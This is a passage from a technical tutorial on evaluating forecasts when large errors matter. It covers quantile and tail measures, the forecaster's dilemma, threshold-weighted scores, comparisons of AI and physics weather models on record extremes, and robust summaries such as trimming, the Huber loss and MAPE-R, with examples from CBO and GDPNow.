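against 100 for always forecasting 0. Squared error penalises the missed spike heavily, but the best response to that penalty is to raise every forecast by 1, which warns nobody.

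Partial knowledge makes little difference to this. Suppose a forecaster can narrow the spike down to ten of the hundred days, each with a 10% chance. The mean is then 10 on those days and 0 on the rest. The information is valuable, since the risk on those days is ten times the average, but the MSE only falls to 90 and the forecast still never looks like a spike.

A user who needs to prepare for spikes should ask for a high quantile instead. The pinball loss for the $q$-quantile is

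$$L_q(e) = \begin{cases} q\,e & \text{if } e \ge 0 \\ (1-q)\,\lvert e\rvert & \text{if } e < 0 \end{cases}$$

With $q = 0.95$, the loss from a shortfall is 19 times the loss from an equal surplus. The 95% quantile is 100 on any day when the chance of a spike exceeds 5%, so the same forecaster should now report 100 on all ten risky days.

| Forecast on the ten risky days (0 on the others) | MSE | Mean pinball loss, $q = 0.95$ |
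|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.95 |
| 10 (the mean) | **90** | 0.90 |
| 100 (the 95% quantile) | 900 | **0.45** |

The quantile forecast gives nine false alarms, which MSE penalises heavily, but it halves the loss for a user with these costs. If several users have different costs, the forecaster can report the 10% probability itself and let each user decide when to act. The Brier score then measures how good the probabilities are.

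### Measures that look only at the largest errors

An analyst can also measure large misses directly, and report the result beside MSE or MAE. Three simple options are an upper quantile of the absolute errors, the share of errors above a tolerance $c$, and the maximum:

$$Q_{0.95} = \min\left\{r : \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{1}\{\lvert e_i\rvert \le r\} \ge 0.95\right\}, \qquad S_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{1}\{\lvert e_i\rvert > c\}, \qquad M = \max_i \lvert e_i\rvert$$

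The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The table shows these measures and the mean of the worst 5% of errors for the two models and for a third that always forecasts 50.

| Measure | Catches the spike | Always 0 | Always 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% quantile | 1 | **0** | 50 |
| Share of errors above 10 | **0%** | 1% | 100% |
| Maximum | **1** | 100 | 50 |
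| Mean of the worst 5% | **1** | 20 | 50 |

The model that always forecasts 0 scores better on the 95% quantile because it fails on only 1% of days, well below the 5% at which this quantile breaks down. The quantile also doesn't measure how bad the worst 5% of errors are. If the four largest errors out of a hundred grew from 20 to 2,000, it wouldn't change. The mean of the worst 5% avoids both problems, but a single error can push it up without limit.

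Like the median absolute error, the 95% quantile of absolute errors is minimised by forecasting the midpoint of an interval, in this case the shortest one that holds 95% of the probability. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, that interval runs from 0 to 3.00, so its midpoint is 1.50. Forecasting 1.50 instead of the mean cuts the 95% quantile of the errors from 2.00 to 1.50, even though the forecaster knows no more about the future.

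The share of errors above a tolerance suits cases where the harm begins at a known limit, such as the capacity of a spare truck. It doesn't distinguish an error just over the limit from a far larger one, and the ranking of methods can depend on the tolerance chosen. In the ten-product example, 10% of method A's errors and all of method B's exceed a tolerance of 3 tonnes. With a tolerance of 10 tonnes, A's share is still 10% but B's is zero. The firm should therefore set the tolerance before it sees the results.

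The maximum absolute error depends on a single case. By this measure, always forecasting 50 beats always forecasting 0, although the first is wrong by 50 every day. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of forecasts. For normal errors centred on zero, the largest absolute error is typically about 1.8 standard deviations among ten forecasts and about 3.4 among a thousand. Comparing two methods by their maxima is therefore fair only if both forecast the same cases. The maximum is still useful for finding a case worth investigating.

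### Temperatures in France and hurricane tracks

*Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part i* uses both RMSE and the 95% quantile of absolute errors. The researchers, most of them at the French weather service, consider large temperature errors worse than small ones and regard the two measures as complementary. They combined forecasts from several weather models for 33 French stations, from 6 to 84 hours ahead, and updated the weights as new observations arrived. Their main benchmark was the weighting method behind the US National Blend of Models.

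| Method | RMSE (°C) | 95% quantile (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the new combinations | 1.24 | 2.53 |
| National Blend method | 1.31 | 2.64 |
| Best single forecast at each station and lead time | 1.37 | 2.8 |

The best combination improved on the National Blend method by 5% on RMSE and 4% on the 95% quantile. The gain in RMSE was statistically significant for 93.3% of station and lead-time pairs, but the gain in the quantile was significant for none. The tail may still have improved, but a tail quantile depends on few errors and so varies more by chance, which makes a gain harder to detect.

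The 95% quantile of absolute error adds little to RMSE in this study. For normal errors centred on zero, the quantile is 1.96 times the RMSE, and for every method in the study the ratio is between 1.85 and 2.06. This is common, because the ratio isn't very sensitive to heavy tails. It is 2.12 for a Laplace distribution and 1.84 for Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails than the normal. At the 99.9% quantile, the ratios are 3.3 for the normal, 4.9 for the Laplace and 7.5 for the t distribution. An analyst worried about rare disasters needs a quantile that high, and enough forecasts to estimate it.

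The study also describes a real case in which good average accuracy didn't help with an unusual event. For about ten days one December, nearly every forecast for Chamonix, in the Alps, was too warm. Only the forecasts of the 10% and 30% quantiles of temperature stayed close to the observations. The combinations gave those two almost no weight because they had been poor on average over the preceding months. Even though the combinations learned from squared errors, ten days of large misses weren't enough to outweigh a long record of moderate ones.

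The US National Hurricane Center uses an upper quantile for a different purpose, to show the public how far a storm may stray from its forecast track. Its forecast cone encloses a set of circles along the track. According to the center's *Products and Services Update for 2026 Hurricane Season* (2026), each circle is large enough to contain two-thirds of the official forecast errors from 2021 to 2025. In the Atlantic, the radius is 39 nautical miles for a forecast one day ahead, 95 for three days and 200 for five.

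When the cone appeared in 2002, its radius was the mean error over the previous ten years. In 2007 the Center switched to the 67th percentile of five years of errors. The percentile is easier to interpret, because a circle with the mean error as its radius has no fixed chance of containing the storm. But one storm position in three falls outside its circle, and the radius does not measure how far outside.

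In 2026 the Center began testing a version with ellipses, based on the 90th percentiles of the errors along and across the track. It expects the storm's centre to fall within each ellipse 90% of the time. For that, the ellipse's half-lengths have to be longer than the two percentiles. If they were equal to the percentiles, and the two errors were independent and normal, the ellipse would contain the centre only about 74% of the time.

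### The forecaster's dilemma

It is a mistake to score only the extreme cases, even when they are the ones that matter. The table gives scores for three forecasters from the spike example, first on all hundred days and then only on the day of the spike.

| Forecaster | MSE, all days | Squared error, spike day only |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10 on the ten risky days, otherwise 0 | **90** | 8,100 |
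| Always 100 | 9,900 | **0** |

If only the one spike day in 100 is scored, always forecasting a spike gives a perfect score because the 99 false alarms are ignored. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named this problem. A forecaster who expects people to check forecasts only after a catastrophe does best by always predicting one.

Less absurd forecasts benefit too. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes with mean 0 and variance 1. A "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part of each outcome, which accounts for a third of the variance. An "unconditional" forecaster always reports 0. An "extremist" adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast.

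| Forecaster | MAE, all outcomes | MSE, all outcomes | MAE, top 5% | MSE, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | **0.64** | **0.67** | 1.35 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 0.99 | 2.04 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 6.96 | **1.16** | **1.61** |

Switching between absolute and squared errors doesn't help. The fault lies in choosing the cases by their outcomes. The highest outcomes are mostly those that chance pushed upwards, so even a perfect forecast is too low for them on average, and adding a constant brings it closer. In general, if the analyst scores squared errors only when the outcome exceeds a threshold $t$, the best forecast is no longer the mean but

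$$E[Y \mid Y > t]$$

which is the mean on the assumption that an extreme will occur. The distortion is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. When the perfect forecaster in the simulation knew nearly everything about each outcome, the extremist lost even on the top 5%.

It is easy to fall into this trap without formal scoring. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a supermarket that runs out of strawberries by midday. Someone asks whether the forecast had predicted such high demand, and it usually hadn't, even if the forecasts were right on average. A manager who reviews only the days with empty shelves will conclude that the forecasts are too low and raise them, without considering the waste on other days.

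The simplest remedy is to score every case. If the analyst wants to look at a subset, Lerch and colleagues recommend choosing it by the forecast instead of the outcome. For example, measuring accuracy on days when the forecast was above 50 is fair because it counts false alarms.

### Giving extremes more weight without dropping the other cases

Another remedy is a score that emphasises extremes but still penalises false alarms. For point forecasts, Taggart proposed one in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021). It splits the squared error into two parts, one for the region above a threshold $t$ and one for the region below. For a forecast $x$ and an outcome $y$, the upper part is

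$$s_t(x,y) = \begin{cases} (x-y)^2 & \text{if } x>t,\ y>t \quad \text{(hit)} \\ (y-t)^2 & \text{if } x\le t,\ y>t \quad \text{(miss)} \\ (x-t)^2 + 2(x-t)(t-y) & \text{if } x>t,\ y\le t \quad \text{(false alarm)} \\ 0 & \text{if } x\le t,\ y\le t \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 50, a forecaster who always reports 100 in the spike example incurs a penalty of 7,500 for each false alarm and averages 7,425. A forecaster who always reports 0 averages 25, from the one miss. This score therefore avoids the dilemma, and reporting the mean is still an optimal strategy.

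It has drawbacks for someone who wants warnings. The forecaster who reports 10 on the ten risky days also scores 25, because the score treats every forecast below the threshold as if it were at the threshold and so loses all the information about which days were risky. Lowering the threshold to 5 recovers some of it, with this forecaster scoring 87.75 against 90.25 for always forecasting 0, but 5 is hardly an extreme value.

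The other drawback is that the score penalises false alarms more than misses. A miss with the forecast 50 below the threshold and the outcome 50 above it gets a penalty of 2,500, while a false alarm of the same size gets 7,500. This three-to-one ratio comes from keeping the mean as the target, and Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, warn against reading it as a ratio of economic costs. For most hazards, misses probably cost more than false alarms.

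Probability forecasts offer a better solution. Let $F(z)$ be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $z$. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score is

$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{y} w(z)\,F(z)^2\,dz + \int_{y}^{\infty} w(z)\,\bigl(1-F(z)\bigr)^2\,dz$$

For each $z$, the squared term is a Brier score for the event that the outcome is at most $z$. The weight $w(z)$ determines which values of $z$ count, for example only those above 50. Every case still enters the average, and a forecaster can't improve the expected score by misreporting. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, with all the weight on the top 5% of the range of outcomes, the perfect forecaster scores 0.018, the unconditional one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575.

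The gap between the first two is small, though, and extra weight on the tail isn't always worthwhile. Lerch and colleagues tested how often each score identified the better of two forecasts. The weighted scores were often no better than the ordinary ones, because they leave out much of the evidence. A weighted score makes most sense when one forecast is better in the tail and the other is better elsewhere.

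### AI and physics-based forecasts of record-breaking weather

These choices were central to a 2026 dispute about weather forecasts. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, and many now beat traditional physics-based models on average accuracy. It was unclear whether they could also forecast events more extreme than any in their training data.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with HRES, a single high-resolution run of the physics model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The study collected every case in 2020 in which a location on land broke its 1979–2017 record for the month: 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. Over all temperature forecasts, two of the three AI models had a lower RMSE than HRES at most lead times. But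 on the records alone, HRES had the lowest RMSE at almost every lead time, for all three kinds of record.

This comparison selects cases by their outcomes, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Biegert and colleagues repeated it with forecasts for 2022 and added measures that count false alarms. With squared errors on the records alone, HRES again came out ahead. With Taggart's score, an AI model called Aurora was generally the best, and at longer lead times HRES was considerably worse than all the AI models. The reason is clear from what each model forecast for every 100 heat records that occurred, calculated here from the error rates that Biegert and colleagues report:

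| Model | Records forecast | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 152 | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 60 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora (AI) | 38 | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 37 | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES catches about twice as many heat records as Aurora but raises about nine times as many false alarms. RMSE calculated only on the records leaves out false alarms, which make up 86% of HRES's total under Taggart's score. Neither measure is enough to decide which model is more useful. For a user who acts whenever a model forecasts a record, HRES is the better choice if a miss is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and Aurora is better otherwise.

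AI models trained on squared errors forecast something close to the mean, which is rarely extreme, whereas HRES forecasts one possible course of the weather, extremes included. Biegert and colleagues therefore also converted each model's point forecasts into probabilities, using the observed relation between its forecasts and the outcomes, and scored these with a threshold-weighted CRPS. On this score, HRES no longer had a consistent lead. Using the same approach, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that AI models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings.

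Zhang and colleagues have two replies to the charge that their selection of cases decided the result. The first is that HRES also did better when they selected cases by the forecasts. But they used only cases in which both HRES and GraphCast forecast a record, which leaves out every false alarm that HRES raised alone. The second reply is stronger because it counts those false alarms. When they varied how readily each model signals a record, HRES had fewer false alarms than the AI models for the same share of records caught. This result conflicts with the finding of Biegert and colleagues that the models contain roughly the same information about extremes. The two studies used different years and partly different models, and Zhang and colleagues checked the main AI models and HRES against different reference data.

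In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of different targets by comparing only probability forecasts. Each came from an ensemble, a set of 50 or more forecasts that represent possible outcomes. They scored forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, and from the European Centre's physics ensemble, with and without a statistical correction for its typical errors.

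| Ensemble | Reduction in Brier score for heat records, 3 days ahead | Records observed per record forecast, 3 days ahead | Share of records above every member, 12 hours to 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Physics, corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 24% | about 0.97 | 9–17% |

Both AI ensembles beat the physics ensemble, by about as much on heat records as on more moderate heat. During the July 2022 heatwave in London, every member of the physics ensemble forecast too low a temperature even 12 hours ahead.

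The last column includes only records that occurred, so it can favour ensembles that forecast too many. The corrected physics ensemble does as well as the AI models on that measure, but it forecast about 39% more records than occurred. Its Brier score, which includes every case, is much worse than theirs.

The same study shows the dilemma within a single physics model. On heat records, the single HRES run was warmer than the mean of the physics ensemble in more than 80% of cases, and its RMSE was much lower. Wessel and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which smooths out extremes, rather than to greater skill in the single run.

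Their result depends on which data define a record. The European Centre has two reconstructions of past weather, and for 2022 one contains 795,818 heat records and the other 622,799, with only 317,268 in common. The AI ensembles clearly beat the physics ensemble when scored against the first, which resembles the data used to fine-tune them. Results against the second were mixed, and the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some lead times. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, on which neither AI model had trained directly. At these stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 10% better than the physics ensemble's three days ahead and 19% better three and a half days ahead. For heat, this is stronger evidence than any comparison of RMSE on records alone, but it covers a single year and doesn't extend to wind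 or cold.

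## When large misses should not decide the result

Some large errors are poor evidence about which method forecasts better. There are four reasons to limit their influence, each with a different remedy.

| Reason | Remedy | When the remedy misleads |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded value is wrong | Correct it, or drop the case for every method | The analyst checks only the values behind large errors |
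| The denominator is close to zero | Change the scaling | The error in the original units was also large |
| No method could have foreseen the event | Report results with and without it | Events of that kind keep happening |
| The question is about typical performance | Change the summary operator | The user pays for the total error |

Only the last reason could apply to method A's 20-tonne miss on the tenth product. Method B's small miss on the same product suggests that the recorded value is right and the sales were foreseeable. The errors are in tonnes, so they have no denominator.

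### Wrong values and unforeseeable events

Correcting recording mistakes is uncontroversial, but the analyst has to check all the data for them. Checking only the values behind one method's large errors will remove the mistakes that hurt that method and leave those that help it.

Even a legitimate correction to the data changes the scores. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares the economic forecasts behind Congress's budget projections, and statistical agencies often revise the data it forecasts. In *CBO's Economic Forecasting Record*, CBO (2023) reports an RMSE of 1.3 percentage points for its two-year forecasts of economic growth when measured against the latest data, but 1.2 against the data available just after each two-year period.

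Sometimes nobody can recover the true value, or the value is right but nobody could have foreseen it. Absolute errors then give some protection that squared errors don't. For two forecasts $a$ and $b$ of the same value $y$,

$$\bigl|\,\lvert y-a\rvert - \lvert y-b\rvert\,\bigr| \le \lvert a-b\rvert, \qquad (y-a)^2-(y-b)^2 = (b-a)(2y-a-b)$$

The absolute errors of two methods on a single case can't differ by more than the gap between their forecasts, however extreme the outcome, whereas the difference between their squared errors has no such limit.

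Suppose a shop sells 100 tonnes in every ordinary month. One method always forecasts 101 and another always forecasts 97. In an ordinary month, the first is better by 2 tonnes in absolute error and by 8 in squared error. Then a fire closes the shop for a month and it sells nothing. For that month, the second method is better by 4 tonnes in absolute error and by 792 in squared error, only because it always forecasts too little. The first method needs 2 ordinary months to make up the difference under absolute errors and 99 under squared errors. Leaving the month of the fire out of the comparison makes sense here, provided the analyst also reports the result with that month included.

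### Trimming, winsorising and the Huber loss

When the aim is to measure typical performance, three standard tools reduce the influence of large errors without going as far as the median. Trimming discards the most extreme errors. If $\lvert e\rvert_{(1)} \le \dots \le \lvert e\rvert_{(n)}$ are the absolute errors in order of size, the mean after trimming the $k$ largest is

$$T_k = \frac{1}{n-k}\sum_{i=1}^{n-k}\lvert e\rvert_{(i)}$$

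Many trimmed means also discard the $k$ smallest values. This matters for ratios and geometric means, where tiny values can dominate, but tiny absolute errors do not distort an arithmetic mean.

Winsorising keeps every error but replaces those beyond a lower limit $l$ or an upper limit $u$ with the limit itself:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\bigl\{\max(\lvert e_i\rvert,\,l),\,u\bigr\}$$

The Huber loss squares small errors and lets large ones count only in proportion to their size. With a threshold $\delta$, it is

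$$H_\delta(e) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 & \text{if } \lvert e\rvert\le\delta \\ \delta\left(\lvert e\rvert-\tfrac{1}{2}\delta\right) & \text{if } \lvert e\rvert>\delta\end{cases}$$

On the ten series, the tools give these results:

| Measure | Method A | Method B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE, untreated | 6.60 | 4 | B |
| RMSE after trimming each method's largest error | 2 | 4 | A |
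| RMSE with an upper limit of 10 tonnes | 3.69 | 4 | A |
| RMSE with an upper limit of 12 tonnes | 4.24 | 4 | B |
| Mean Huber loss, threshold of 3 tonnes | 7.35 | 7.5 | A |
| Mean Huber loss, threshold of 5 tonnes | 10.55 | 8 | B |

Whether A or B ranks first depends on settings that the data do not determine. The ranking changes at an upper limit of about 11.1 tonnes with winsorising and at a threshold of about 3.2 tonnes with the Huber loss. Trimming requires guessing how many errors are bad. If A had missed two products by 20 tonnes, trimming one error would leave its mean absolute error at 4 tonnes, the same as B's.

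The Huber loss also limits the effect of large misses less than its reputation suggests. If A's miss grew from 20 to 200 tonnes, its mean Huber loss with a threshold of 3 would rise from 7.35 to 61.35, because the loss still grows with the error and the arithmetic mean grows with it. The Huber estimator, however, uses the same formula to summarise the absolute errors by the number $\theta$ that minimises $\sum_i H_\delta(\lvert e_i\rvert-\theta)$. For method A with a threshold of 3, this number is 2.33 tonnes whether the miss is 20 tonnes or 200. Estimators of this type are called M-estimators. Tukey's version gives no weight to errors far enough from the rest.

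All three tools also change the target of the measure. For the exponential distribution with mean 1, the forecasts with the best expected scores are:

| Measure | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 |
| Huber loss, threshold of 1 | 0.84 |
| Absolute error | 0.69 |
| Absolute error, largest 10% trimmed | 0.60 |
| Absolute error, upper limit of 1 | 0.49 |

The Huber loss has a target between the median and the mean, and its position depends on the threshold. For the product that sells 0 units with probability 0.6 and 10 otherwise, the best forecast under a threshold of 2 is 1.33 units, and it reaches the mean of 4 only when the threshold is at least 6. The last two targets in the table lie below the median, and neither has a name that a manager could use to request it from a forecaster. An analyst who limits errors this way should first check that the competing methods forecast the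 same feature of the distribution, because otherwise the limit may favour the method that forecasts too low.

### Fixed limits on relative errors

Winsorising is most common with relative errors, because a naive forecast that happens to be almost exact makes the ratio very large. Armstrong and Collopy replaced every relative absolute error below 0.01 with 0.01 and every one above 10 with 10. They saw one advantage over trimming, which is that winsorising retains some information about the extreme errors, but they acknowledged that it raises the question of which limits are appropriate.

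The choice of upper limit can change which forecast looks better. In the earlier example of a product whose sales hardly moved, the relative error was 0.50 on nine products and 100 on the tenth, with an arithmetic mean of 10.45. An upper limit of 10 lowers the mean to 1.45, so the method still looks worse than the naive forecast. A limit of 5 lowers it to 0.95, so the method looks better. The result changes at a limit of 5.5, and the firm's business gives no reason to choose a limit above or below that.

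Armstrong and Collopy mostly used geometric means for relative errors, which makes the exact limit less important. But their limits are also flawed because they are asymmetrical, allowing a hundredfold improvement (a ratio of 0.01) but only a tenfold deterioration (a ratio of 10). Suppose one method's error is a fiftieth of another's on one series and fifty times as large on a second series. The ratios are 0.02 and 50, and their geometric mean is 1, as it should be. Winsorising reduces the 50 to 10, which lowers the geometric mean to 0.45. If the analyst swaps the two methods, the result is again 0.45, so each method appears to have less than half the error of the other.

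Limits of 0.1 and 10, or 0.01 and 100, avoid this contradiction. Adding up each series' errors before dividing is better still, because few ratios then reach the limits, so the exact limits hardly matter.

### Skewed percentage errors in population forecasts

Demographers have debated outliers for decades, mostly in forecasts for many places at one date. Their usual measure is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). In a commentary printed with Armstrong and Collopy's 1992 reply, Ahlburg reported that ten of seventeen papers on population forecasting used MAPE, and that none of the seventeen gave a reason for choosing its measure.

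Absolute percentage errors can't fall below zero but have no upper limit, so a few counties with very large errors pull the mean (MAPE) well above the error in most counties. *Population forecast accuracy* (Rayer, 2007) compared MAPE with the median and an M-estimator. For most methods and horizons, MAPE was about 30–40% higher on average than these robust measures.

The demographers Swanson, Tayman and Barr argued that MAPE therefore makes population forecasts look less accurate than they are, and proposed a rescaled version, MAPE-R. The analyst first applies a Box–Cox transformation, which raises each absolute percentage error $x_i$ to a power $\lambda$ chosen to make the distribution as symmetrical as possible. The analyst then averages the results and converts the average back to percentages. In one formula,

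$$\text{MAPE-R} = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i^{\lambda}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is MAPE, and as $\lambda$ approaches zero it approaches the geometric mean. For ten-year forecasts of the 2000 population of 2,481 US counties, the best $\lambda$ was 0.272. MAPE was 6.21%, about 40% above the median error, while MAPE-R was 4.42%, almost the same as the median. In the 35 states where tests indicated that a transformation was needed, MAPE-R averaged 26% lower than MAPE. Applying the same $\lambda$ to method A's ten errors gives 2.72 tonnes, between their geometric mean of 2.52 and their MAE of 3.8.

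Those who favour MAPE-R over trimming or the median point out that it uses every error. M-estimators have done well in similar tests, but few users of population forecasts know them. *Electricity forecasting on the individual household level enhanced based on activity patterns* shows one way to introduce them gently. It reports a "resistant MAPE", which uses the Huber estimator, beside an ordinary MSE. A US Census Bureau staff paper, *Evaluating Forecast Error in State Population Projections Using Census 2000 Counts*, applies the transformation approach to states.

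Coleman and Swanson were more cautious in a later paper, *On MAPE-R as a measure of cross-sectional estimation and forecast accuracy* (2007). They showed that MAPE-R in effect estimates the median of the distribution behind the errors, and in their simulations it estimated that median much more efficiently than the sample median did. But the Box–Cox transformation is unstable, so they suggested further research on the geometric mean, which needs no estimate of $\lambda$. They found no reason to rule out MAPE-R.

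The estimated power $\lambda$ also complicates comparisons. It was 0.361 for counties in Washington state and 0.110 for those in Pennsylvania, so the two states' MAPE-R values come from different formulas. MAPE-R was 14% below MAPE in Washington and 39% below it in Pennsylvania. If an analyst estimates $\lambda$ separately for each forecasting method, large errors count for less in the score of the method whose errors are more skewed. Using one $\lambda$ for all methods fixes this.

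The argument that MAPE "overstates" error, like the similar complaint about RMSE, is right only if the reader wants to know the error for a typical county. But a state government also bears the large errors when it pays for schools in the wrong places.

### Pandemic quarters in official accuracy records

The COVID-19 pandemic is a strong candidate for a one-off shock. GDPNow, a model run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, estimates US economic growth in the current quarter before the official figure is published. Higgins (2021), who created the model, described its errors in 2020 as "extremely large".

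In *An Evaluation of GDP Nowcasts during the Pandemic*, Higgins and McTier (2022) evaluated forecasts separately for the periods before and after the pandemic began. In the five and a half years before the pandemic, GDPNow's final forecasts and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists both had an MAE of about 0.5 percentage points. From the start of the pandemic until early 2022, the MAE was 1.9 percentage points for GDPNow and 1.7 for the survey.

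The headline error figures on the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* page include the pandemic. From the third quarter of 2011 to the second quarter of 2025, the MAE is 0.77 points and the RMSE is 1.17. If the pandemic period is the nine quarters from the start of 2020 to early 2022, it contains 16% of the quarters and, by a rough estimate, 40% of the total absolute error.

| Quarters included | GDPNow's MAE (percentage points) |
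|---|---|
| Five and a half years before the pandemic | about 0.5 |
| Pandemic, to early 2022 | 1.9 |
| All, 2011–2025 | 0.77 |
| All except the nine pandemic quarters (estimate) | about 0.55 |

The overall figure of 0.77 describes neither period well. It also falls slowly as new quarters are added; the Atlanta Fed reported 0.82 for the record up to the third quarter of 2022. The figure without the pandemic is a better guide to the likely error of the next estimate in a calm quarter, while the 1.9 figure shows how the model performs in a crisis.

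Leaving out the whole period would hide a fault that the Atlanta Fed corrected, even though nobody could have foreseen the shock that caused it. According to Higgins and McTier, the large swings of mid-2020 distorted the model's later forecasts of government spending, particularly by state and local governments. They compared the original model with an adjusted version over the five quarters from the start of 2021, and the adjusted version was clearly better at forecasting state and local spending.

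CBO also includes the pandemic years in its economic forecasting record. Its largest two-year inflation error in the main comparison came from the forecast of early 2021. Forecasters expected inflation of roughly 2% by 2022, but it was 4.7% in 2021 and 8.0% in 2022. The RMSE for all 41 forecasts since 1981 is 1.1 percentage points. CBO doesn't publish the RMSE without the 2021 forecast, but it is about 0.9 by a rough calculation, so that one forecast probably accounts for more than a third of the total squared error.

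Besides the RMSE, CBO reports a trimmed measure called the "two-thirds spread", which is the range of the signed errors after removing the highest sixth and the lowest sixth. The two measures can rank forecasters differently. For wage growth over two years, CBO has a lower RMSE than the Administration (1.8 points against 1.9) but a wider two-thirds spread (3.0 against 2.7). The gaps are small, but the RMSE alone would not show that CBO's errors are more spread out in the middle of the distribution.

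### The case against resisting outliers

In the 1992 commentaries with Armstrong and Collopy, Taylor objected to trimming in finance because large price changes have real consequences. A bank that leaves crash days out of its evaluation has still lost money on those days. He called the choice between squared and absolute errors neglected in finance. Because some outliers are so large, he thought researchers should check whether their results hold under both measures, rather than always square the errors. He also noted that serious claims about forecasts in finance usually come with an evaluation of the economic consequences. Calculating profits and losses makes the treatment of outliers much less contentious, because each miss is weighted by its financial cost.

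The same objection applies outside finance whenever "one-off" events recur. CBO's record covers six recessions since 1980. Some had triggers that looked unique, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 and the pandemic in 2020, but all six led to forecast errors substantially larger than in other years. An analyst who excluded each recession as unforeseeable would be measuring accuracy only in calm years.

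Leaving out the worst episodes would be dangerous for CBO because it also uses past errors to estimate how uncertain its current forecasts are. In 2023 it expected economic growth to average 1.9% a year over the next five years, with about a two-thirds chance that growth would average between 0.6% and 3.1%. The width of that range comes from an RMSE of 1.2 percentage points. Leaving out the worst episodes would narrow the range without making the future any more predictable.

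A median can hide large misses even when it includes every error. The property website Zillow publishes the median error of its home-value estimates and the shares of estimates within 5%, 10% and 20% of the sale price. The following invented figures for two estimators show why the shares are useful.

| Estimator | Median error | Within 5% | Within 10% | Within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 85% | 96% | 99% |
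| Second | 2% | 60% | 75% | 88% |

The medians are identical, yet the second estimator misses by more than 20% on 12 homes in 100 and the first on only 1.

How much large misses matter depends on who is using the estimates. A homeowner who wants to know how far off a typical estimate is can look at the median error. Someone who used the estimates to make offers on many homes would care a great deal about the large errors, and about whether they were too high or too low. Owners are more likely to accept offers that are too high, so this buyer would end up with a disproportionate share of the overestimated homes.

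### Rules for leaving errors out

The analyst should fix the rule before seeing the results. Anyone who knows the ten errors can choose an upper limit of 10 tonnes to make A win on RMSE or 12 tonnes to make B win, and either number looks reasonable in a report. A rule based on causes or dates, such as "months in which a shop was closed", leaves less room for this than one based on the size of the errors.

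A rule set in advance may not fit every case. In its charts, CBO marks a forecast as overlapping a recession if the overlap lasts at least six months. The 2020 recession was so short that CBO reduced the requirement to three months for 2020 and later. The change was sensible, since under the original rule the pandemic would have counted as an ordinary period, and CBO explained it in the notes to the charts. An analyst who has to change a rule late should also explain the change, and show the results under the old rule.

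The same cases should also be left out for every method. Ordinary trimming breaks this rule because it removes each method's own worst errors. Two methods that fail badly on different products can then both get excellent scores, and those scores cover different sets of products. If the firm leaves out the tenth product, it should do so for both A and B, and for a good reason other than A's poor result.

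Finally, the analyst should publish which cases the rule removed and why, how each method did on them, and the overall result with them included. CBO (2026) did something close to this in its review of budget projections for fiscal year 2025, when customs duties brought in far more than CBO had projected. By convention, CBO counts the effects of non-routine policy changes as projection errors. The body of the review follows that convention, but CBO also published a table of results with and without customs duties.

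| Projection of January 2025 | Including customs duties | Excluding customs duties |
|---|---|---|
| Error in revenues | 4% too low | 2% too low |
| Error in the deficit | $101 billion too high | $13 billion too low |

Readers can use the first column if they think CBO should have anticipated the new tariffs, or the second if they only want to judge its forecasts of the rest of the budget.

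## Testing whether a ranking holds, and what to report

The firm wants to know whether the method that ranks first on these ten products would also rank first on the next ten. That depends mostly on how often method A fails. Suppose A always misses by 2 tonnes, except on a certain share of products, where it misses by 20, and B always misses by 4. Over a very large number of products, A then ranks first as long as its failure rate stays below these limits:

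| Measure | Highest failure rate at which A still ranks first |
|---|---|
| RMSE | 3.0% |
| MAE | 11.1% |
| GMAE | 30.1% |
| MdAE | 50% |

A failed on one of the ten products. The exact 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from 0.3% to 44.5%, so either method could be better on RMSE, MAE or GMAE. Only A's lead on the median is secure. To be 95% confident that A's failure rate is below the limit for MAE, the firm would need to see no more than one failure in 41 forecasts, or no more than one in 155 for RMSE.

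### Standard errors and heavy tails

The standard error of a measure is the typical distance between its value in a sample and its long-run value. For $n$ independent errors, the squared standard errors are

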